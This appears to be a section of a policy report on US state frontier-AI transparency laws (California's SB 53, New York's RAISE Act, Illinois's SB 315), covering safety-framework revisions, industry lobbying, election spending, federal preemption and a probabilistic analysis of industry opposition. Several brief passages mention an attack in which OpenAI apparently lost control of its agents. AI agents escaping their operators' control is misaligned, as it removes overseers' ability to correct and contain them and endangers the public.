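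Data-breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states that passed these laws at different times, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Their method also can't fully determine how much of any reduction came from companies improving their security and how much from people who received a notice protecting themselves, for instance by freezing their credit.

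The frontier AI laws differ from these examples in who produces the information and who has a reason to use it.

| Disclosure | Who produces the information | Who might respond | Whether they bear the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Government inspectors | Investors | No |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Yes |
| Surgery report cards | The state, from hospital data | Patients and their doctors | Patients do |
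| Breach notices | The company | People whose data was stolen | Yes |
| SB 53 frameworks and model reports | The developer | Customers, investors, employees and officials | Mostly no more than anyone else |

Mine-safety disclosure is the most encouraging comparison because investors responded to a danger to other people. But those investors read citations from government inspectors and could compare injuries across mines. Readers of an AI safety framework have only the developer's own account and no record of past catastrophes to compare it with.

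### The general dispute over disclosure

Law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) made the best-known general case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that people usually don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they read, and can't use them to make better decisions. Each new disclosure also leaves less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring them because disclosure looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people. A disclosure requirement may also take the place of a rule that would work better.

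Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) had already given a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies. They argue that disclosure works when people get information they can use when they are making a decision, and when companies notice and respond to what those people do. A grade in a restaurant window fits this description well. On this account, disclosure laws often fail because they are badly designed. However, the Los Angeles restaurant grades were among their main examples of success, and the re-examination of those grades came twelve years after their book.

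Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices. Their argument is therefore weaker against SB 53, whose documents can be useful even if few people read them. The Midas Project needed only a handful of staff to find that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing. But a watchdog can't do much to penalize a developer unless it persuades customers, investors or the attorney general to act.

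SB 53 also does badly on Fung, Graham and Weil's more favorable test. The act doesn't require developers to use a common format or common tests, and few people consult a safety framework when they choose a model. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries should make comparison easier, but each developer will still choose what to measure.

### Safety frameworks before SB 53

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what developers had promised before SB 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

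A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers take this as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do. The score doesn't prove that one company could adopt all of these practices at once, or that what works at one company would work at another.

The frameworks were weakest on some of the most basic questions. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Nine scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

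Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in their safety frameworks, not what they did. A company that ignored an excellent framework would therefore score well, while one with good safety practices would score badly if its framework was short. The criteria also describe an ideal that no AI company had met, so a score of 34% is not a failing grade in the ordinary sense. SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers worked, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

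The scores are most useful as a baseline. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, which predates SB 53, so their results can't show whether the law worked. Repeating the study with the same criteria could show whether the frameworks have improved since.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) provides a second baseline. It reports an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored companies such as xAI for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also wrote the reports themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, whereas in 2024 they had scored only developers that agreed to submit one.

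The index also covers subjects that SB 53 does not, such as training data and the computing power used in training, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still get a low score. But the 2024 edition shows that outsiders can obtain information without a law. On average, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 indicators.

### The first year under SB 53

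In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess the effects of the new laws. Several later sources describe what companies have published since, but none measures whether the law has reduced risk.

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On December 19, 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised their existing frameworks in 2026, and OpenAI published a new one.

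Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these documents, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or how firmly the company was bound. These are the results for five companies' 2026 revisions:

| Company and revision | Commitments added | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere |
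|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 to 3.0 | 26 | 4 | 56 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 version | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

Meta's revision is the best evidence in the table that frameworks became fuller after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's revision points the other way. It removed the company's promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. Simple counts don't measure the importance of these changes, because they give a pledge to pause the same weight as a minor promise about paperwork.

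The last column also includes some commitments that may have become more binding. Anthropic moved its promises about security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to a compliance document it wrote for SB 53. Zhu counts this as a loss for readers of the original policy, but California can enforce promises in the compliance document. Such moves were rare, and leaving them out doesn't change the overall result that about three quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened those commitments, both before and after 2026.

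Zhu also tested whether companies' own explanations of their revisions identified what had changed. Across all revisions with an explanation, companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. This figure includes changes where the company mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to it. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one.

The rate was 60% for revisions before 2026 and 67% for later ones. With only three earlier revisions and five later ones, the comparison can't show that SB 53 made explanations worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement either. The coding is another weakness, because Anthropic's Claude models did much of it and all of the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

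A company can satisfy SB 53's duty to justify changes to its framework without listing them all, because it only has to explain why the framework changed. xAI's June revision is a more serious concern because Zhu found 44 material changes and no published explanation. If that document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the company appears to have missed a clear disclosure duty.

Companies have disclosed different amounts of information under California's training-data law, AB 2013. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. OpenAI posted a short document with high-level descriptions, and Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement.

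The Future of Life Institute also graded companies' wider safety practices, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Between the winter 2025 edition and this one, the overall grades of the five developers that SB 53 very probably covers changed little or got worse. Meta's rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, xAI's fell from D to F, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. The new edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the grades aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show the broad improvement that a strong early effect might have produced.

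### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its new *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the framework as designed to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws. However, the framework names only California's act and the EU Code of Practice as examples of the laws it should satisfy.

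A framework written for California should meet many of the requirements in the other two states, since their laws are so similar. It could still fall short of the detail New York requires. The section on outside experts in OpenAI's framework, for instance, is a single paragraph that says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

Much of the framework restates the company's existing policy. Its top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the "High" and "Critical" levels in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A reader who compared only the titles and layout could mistake these tiers for new safety rules.

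Some parts are new, at least on paper:

- It sets a much lower threshold of harm than the Preparedness Framework.
- It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate categories, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".
- It commits OpenAI to publish a list of material changes, with justifications, within 30 days.
- It commits OpenAI to decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

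The lower harm threshold comes from California's act, and the two added categories match the European code. This is fairly good evidence that the law changed what OpenAI wrote. The evidence that it changed how OpenAI tested its models is weaker, because OpenAI says it assessed its later models under the older Preparedness Framework.

### New conduct and relabeled practice

Before SB 53 took effect, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the companies it covered "are basically already doing these things" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). The record since then mostly supports her.

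| Practice | Before SB 53 took effect | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Twelve companies had done so | Leading developers revised theirs or wrote separate documents for legal compliance |
| Publishing a report with each model | Common, but xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025 | A legal duty |
| Explaining changes to a framework | Anthropic and OpenAI had published lists of changes; xAI had explained nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI promise a list of changes within 30 days; xAI's June revision had no explanation |
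| Sending California summaries of risk from internal use | No duty to do so | A legal duty, with the summaries kept confidential |

The internal-use summaries are the clearest new activity that the law requires, but the public can't see whether they have led anyone to act. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organizations, warns that under recent laws, information increasingly goes to officials in private. Only the few people in government who read a confidential summary can respond to it.

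California's law may matter most for companies that would otherwise publish less. If a large developer released a model today without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, the state could fine it. The law therefore changes what such a company must disclose, but a report wouldn't make the model safer unless someone used it.

California's influence is also difficult to separate from Europe's, because companies were preparing for both sets of rules at the same time. A study like the one on mines would need similar developers that neither law covers, and there are very few.

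The Hugging Face attack is the closest example in AI of disclosure leading to legal action and then to changes at a company. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack, California sued, and OpenAI adopted more expensive monitoring and began rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI might have made the same changes if the attack had stayed secret, since losing control of its agents was alarming enough by itself. SB 53 also wasn't the reason for the disclosure, which both companies made voluntarily.

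## What the industry opposed, supported and got removed

The developers, trade associations and investors that lobbied on frontier AI laws often disagreed with one another. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both testifying for an Illinois bill that the main technology trade groups opposed.

### AI developers

OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that August that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers to leave California, and that the federal government should handle the security risks of frontier models. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version in a letter to Newsom, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Elon Musk, who owned xAI, also said California should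 probably pass the bill.

A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, reprints Anthropic's letter. Anthropic wrote that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said SB 53 would formalize what Anthropic and its main rivals already did, and so keep companies from cutting back their safety programs to compete.

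Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. It spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom on August 12, 2025, about seven weeks before he signed SB 53. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The New Republic dates this request to after the bill became law. SB 53 adopts this approach only for federal incident-reporting standards.

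During its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, for all his documents about the bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after Governor Hochul secured an agreement to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. In May 2026 they testified for Illinois's SB 315, including the annual audit that the other two states had dropped. CNHI, a newspaper company, reports that OpenAI described the bill as part of an effort to create a national standard, limited to the most capable models and the worst harms.

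The two companies disagreed about another Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill in spring 2026 as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available. Anthropic opposed it, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking immunity for the disasters that frontier AI laws address. SB 315 contains no such shield. Its amendments clarify only that the act itself doesn't create civil liability.

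Developers also split over the EU's voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Some developers have since asked for stricter rules. After the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted California to toughen SB 53. In December 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" during 2027. Newsweek reports that a Microsoft white paper recommends government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

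### Trade associations

The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three other business groups opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless legislators changed it. Their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reprints, acknowledged recent improvements but raised five main objections:

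- **Coverage.** The bill focused on companies with high revenue, although a small company could build an equally dangerous model. The groups gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.
- **Modified models.** The bill did not clearly say that a developer's duties end when an unrelated company substantially changes its model.
- **Secrecy.** Developers would have to send the state summaries of internal risks every three months, and hackers or foreign governments might steal them. Developers would also have to justify redactions, when the bill could simply have exempted sensitive information.
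- **Whistleblowers.** California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, and the new rules used subjective terms such as "specific and substantial danger".
- **Penalties.** A fine of $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error. The groups wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation, and more flexibility when a company couldn't establish the facts of an incident within 15 days.

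The objection about coverage would have made the law broader, and the groups had made the same point about SB 1047.

Trade associations objected more strongly to the original RAISE Act because it required more than disclosure. In May 2025 the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and others, including the free-market groups R Street and TechFreedom, wrote to New York's legislative leaders. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists the signatories. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quotes their complaint about a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning rules that apply before a model has hurt anyone.

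After the bill passed, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it. In *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would violate the First Amendment. He also objected to "ill-defined standards and misplaced liability" and called for federal rules instead. The AI Alliance, which represents developers of open-source AI, said developers can't control what others do with their models and that computing power is an outdated way to decide which models to regulate.

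Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, changed its position as the law changed. In June 2025 it warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" (Tech:NYC, 2025). After Hochul signed the law in December, its president thanked her for promoting "responsible and balanced AI policy" (Samuels, in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*).

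It is less clear how much of the rewrite Tech:NYC wanted. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, notes that a Tech:NYC representative had asked for a law closer to California's. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites unnamed sources who said the group preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than it had asked.

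In Illinois, opposition centered on the audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress considered it premature, and TechNet made a similar argument in committee.

### Investors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047. In New York it worked partly through the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) quotes a memo in which the network supported regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but said the RAISE Act and similar bills went far beyond that.

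The network also spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before Hochul's deadline to sign or veto the bill. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the State Senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the final negotiations.

Some venture capital firms and start-ups supported the original RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favor of it.

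Jeremy Kudon, the American Innovators Network's executive director, told Illinois legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. SB 315 requires audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a typical start-up would not need one. Kudon replied that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that smaller companies building on frontier models might fall within the law's definitions. If they did, they could be subject to its lighter duties on smaller developers, but not to an audit.

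He also complained that Illinois was abandoning the plan for three states to follow the same framework. OpenAI argued for the same bill by citing the goal of a common standard.

### How SB 53 changed

SB 53 was broader in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At that point it had no revenue threshold and protected contractors as well as employees. It would also have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use and, if a release posed a catastrophic risk, their reasons for going ahead.

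The committee then proposed annual audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By the time it considered the bill again on September 11, legislators had removed the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million. They had also removed protection for contractors, including outside auditors and red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave. They had changed the internal assessments to confidential summaries and no longer required developers to explain why they released a dangerous model.

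The committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns but didn't identify who had requested each one. The San Francisco Public Press asked for Wiener's correspondence with the industry, but he didn't reply. Legislative officials declined to release any such documents, which California's open-records law for the Legislature exempts.

The trade associations did not get everything they wanted. SB 53 has no 60-day period to correct violations, and it still has its own whistleblower rules and a default three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The higher revenue threshold also did not address their objection that the law ignored smaller developers.

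### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's law lost provisions in two stages. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), would have required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. It would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

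The version legislators passed in June, which the New York State Senate also publishes, omitted all of these provisions and added a statement that the law gave private parties no right to sue. JD Supra and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggest that the audit requirement was still in that version. They appear to be mistaken, because according to the Senate's text of the 2026 amendments, the version those amendments replaced was S6953-B, which has no audit requirement.

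Some objections may have been out of date. On June 17, CCIA (2025) complained that the bill would remove legal protections that developers use to manage their responsibility for what customers do. This seems to refer to the March draft's rule on contracts, which legislators had already dropped.

The June version also made it harder to blame a developer for harm that someone else caused with its model. The March draft required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

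The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models stayed in the bill until Hochul rewrote it in December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), she replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53. MultiState reports that she threatened a veto if legislators refused. Legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, but not the ban.

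Gounardes blamed "Big Tech and VC bullies" in a post that Fox News quotes. He later called the result a pragmatic compromise and said legislators might try to strengthen it.

Both stages affected the maximum fines. The March draft set them at 5% of the total cost of the computing power used to train a developer's frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation.

| Version of the RAISE Act | Maximum first fine for a developer that spent $1 billion on training | Maximum repeat fine |
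|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | $50 million | $150 million |
| June 2025, as passed | $10 million | $30 million |
| March 2026, as amended | $1 million | $3 million |

The June change lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing power and raised it for those that had spent less.

Hochul's rewrite also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The June version covered any theft of model weights that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final law, like California's, covers theft only if it results in death or injury.

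### Contested provisions and their outcomes

SB 315 changed much less than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its late amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, protected confidential information and postponed the audits to 2028. CNHI reports that these amendments reflected requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the nonprofit Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, but doesn't say which changes came from whom.

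The table lists the main provisions the industry fought over. Where there is no record of any group objecting to a particular provision, the table lists opposition to the whole bill.

| Provision | Bill | Known opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | RAISE Act | Trade associations objected to rules that apply before release | Hochul's rewrite removed it |
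| Independent audit | SB 53 | Trade associations opposed the bill | Legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it by September |
| Independent audit | RAISE Act | CSIS reports "fierce opposition" without naming the opponents | Legislators removed it before the June 2025 vote |
| Independent audit | SB 315 | TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network | Legislators kept it but postponed it to 2028 |
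| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet | Legislators removed contractors but kept some employees |
| Whistleblower protection | RAISE Act | Trade associations opposed the bill | Legislators removed it before the June 2025 vote |
| Fines of up to $10 million | SB 53 | The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet called even $1 million excessive for paperwork errors | Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million |

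### Election spending

Investors and technology executives also tried to influence who writes AI laws. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). It started with more than $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

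Its most prominent target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group said in its first advertisement against him, in December 2025, that his bill "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation". It later spent about $8 million against him.

Groups that favor stronger AI regulation spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice as much. They included Public First Action, which Anthropic backs. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million.

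Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote. Lasher was already the favorite, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to support him. He had also promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against treating it as a simple success for AI money.

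Anthropic helped fund the groups supporting Bores, but the donors that Brown and colleagues name on the other side are Brockman and outside investors, not OpenAI as a company. Rogelberg's description of the race as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore an uneven comparison.

Bores warned that the spending against him would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, agreed that such campaigns are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He said the groups supporting Bores were also signaling that legislators who champion regulation can expect help.

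By late June 2026, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on that year's elections. Groups favoring lighter regulation spent $22 million, and those favoring stronger safety rules spent nearly $28 million. Meta had separately put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly supported candidates friendly to the technology industry in California, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

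Both sides also raised money for Hochul while she was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, held fundraisers for her. Bores and a group of AI experts and engineers co-hosted another, which raised nearly $250,000. These events gave each side access to her but don't show that the money changed her decision.

### Attempts at federal preemption

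Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI to a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. A later attempt to include preemption in the annual defense bill also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on indirect pressure. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The New Republic reports that a draft of the order singled out SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override existing and future state laws.

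In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

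A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Large developers would owe the federal government many of the duties they now owe the states, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and it sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per day. The laws it would displace include AB 2013, California's training-data law.

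The draft would therefore keep much of what the states have enacted and could punish violations more severely, but it would stop states from adding stricter rules on development. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said it would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption.

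## Whether industry opposition shows that a law has effect

Supporters of frontier AI laws often treat the industry's resistance as evidence that the laws matter. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig made this argument about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). Lessig wrote that every large developer would say it already had safety protocols, and asked, "So then, why the opposition?" He answered that auditors and whistleblowers would expose companies that ignored their protocols, so the bill would make "real what the companies say they are already doing".

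The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that backed New York's RAISE Act, reasoned similarly about the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. When an industry-funded super PAC targeted him, Sacha Haworth, the advocacy group's director, called the attacks "a badge of honor and proof" that voters could trust him.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies know what a law will cost them.
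2. They spend effort only against laws that cost them something.
3. They fought the frontier AI laws.
4. Therefore, these laws have an effect.

Other supporters of the same bills have undercut this argument by attributing the opposition to a dislike of regulation in general. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047, said the industry was "allergic to regulation because they've never been meaningfully regulated", according to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). Bores told CNBC that his opponents "don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever", as quoted in *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (Newsio, 2025). If companies would oppose any regulation, their opposition to a particular bill is weak evidence of what that bill does.

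Supporters also tend to describe their bills as modest. Senator Scott Wiener told Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 was "a light touch, basic safety bill". Encode described the RAISE Act's requirements as largely consistent with companies' voluntary commitments. Companies have reason to fight a modest bill only if something other than its safety measures burdens them. Lessig thought that enforcement did.

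### Constraint, cost and risk

Industry opposition to a bill is most directly evidence that companies expect it to burden them. Managers can decide whether to fight a bill by considering its effect on their company, without knowing whether it would make the public safer.

A law can be expensive to comply with and protect nobody, for example if it requires a 500-page report that no one reads. Another law might constrain a company while costing it little at first. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that already has such a plan loses little when the law takes effect. Few companies would lobby hard against a constraint that matters only if they later want to break a promise before rewriting the plan.

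The cost of complying with a law may be real but unrelated to safety. If a developer opposes a law because it expects to spend $5 million on extra testing, its opposition is some evidence that the law would change how it handles risk. But it could object just as strongly to spending $5 million on lawyers.

### Working out the probabilities

Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed laws would impose a significant cost on developers, and that companies oppose 90% of these costly laws and, for other reasons, 60% of the rest. They would then oppose 45 costly laws and 30 others, so 60% of the 75 laws they oppose would be costly. Of the 25 laws they don't oppose, only five, or 20%, would be costly.

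Opposition therefore raises the probability that the law has effect from 50% to 60%, while its absence lowers it to 20%. Opposition multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and its absence divides them by four (0.4 divided by 0.1). Opposition is weaker evidence than its absence because companies in this example also oppose most laws that have no effect.

The result depends heavily on how often companies fight laws that would cost them little:

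| Share of cheap laws that companies fight | Chance that a law is costly if they fight it | Chance that a law is costly if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the starting probability. In the first example, 75% of laws meet opposition and have a 60% chance of being costly, while the other 25% have a 20% chance, which averages to the original 50%. Anyone who treats opposition as a sign that a law is costly must therefore, to be consistent, treat the lack of it as some evidence that the law isn't.

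Companies support some of the laws they don't oppose and ignore others. If they fight whatever costs them money, their support for a law is evidence that it costs them little. Support could be a sign of cost if, for example, companies endorsed eight of the 25 unopposed laws and those eight included all five costly ones, since an endorsed law would then have a 5 in 8 chance of being costly. But it would make no sense for companies that fight costly laws to endorse those five and ignore laws that don't hurt them. Anyone who assumes that companies fight whatever costs them money therefore has to count Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, and its and OpenAI's testimony for Illinois's SB 315, as evidence that those laws cost them little.

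Some critics of SB 53 have reasoned this way. One news article ran under the headline "California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted".

Opposition is even weaker evidence that a law improves public safety. Suppose 40% of costly laws reduce risk, compared with 20% of cheap ones, and that a law has a 30% chance of reducing risk before companies take a position. If opposition is evidence only of a law's cost, it raises that chance to 32%, and its absence lowers the chance to 24%.

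### Lobbying as a costly signal

Economists make a more careful version of the argument. Anyone with an interest in a law can exaggerate, so statements alone are weak evidence of how much is at stake for a group. Spending on lobbying can be stronger evidence, because a group with little at stake wouldn't pay for it.

Spending sets a minimum on what the spender thinks is at stake. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, one industry campaign group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. If its backers thought the money had a 10% chance of succeeding, success had to be worth at least $3 million to them. That is 0.6% of the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, so the campaign would have made sense even if the rules were fairly cheap to comply with.

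A lobbyist may also pay to bluff. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a politician who doesn't know whether voters want a new policy and a lobbyist who does know, but wants the policy either way. The politician can check the lobbyist's claim, but checking takes resources. Lobbyists would always bluff if politicians never checked. Constant checking would stop the bluffing, which would leave politicians with no reason to check. In the equilibrium Rasmusen describes, the lobbyist sometimes bluffs and the politician sometimes checks.

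Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and winning is worth $10 million. The politician has to check 80% of the time to make bluffing unprofitable. A bluffer then wins 20% of the time, for an average gain of $2 million, which just covers the cost of the campaign.

Rasmusen's equations imply that the politician's trust in the lobbyist should depend on how expensive the claim is to check, compared with the harm of a wrong decision, and not on how much the lobbyist spent. If checking costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the lobbyist is telling the truth 80% of the time. If it costs two-fifths as much, the lobbyist is telling the truth 60% of the time.

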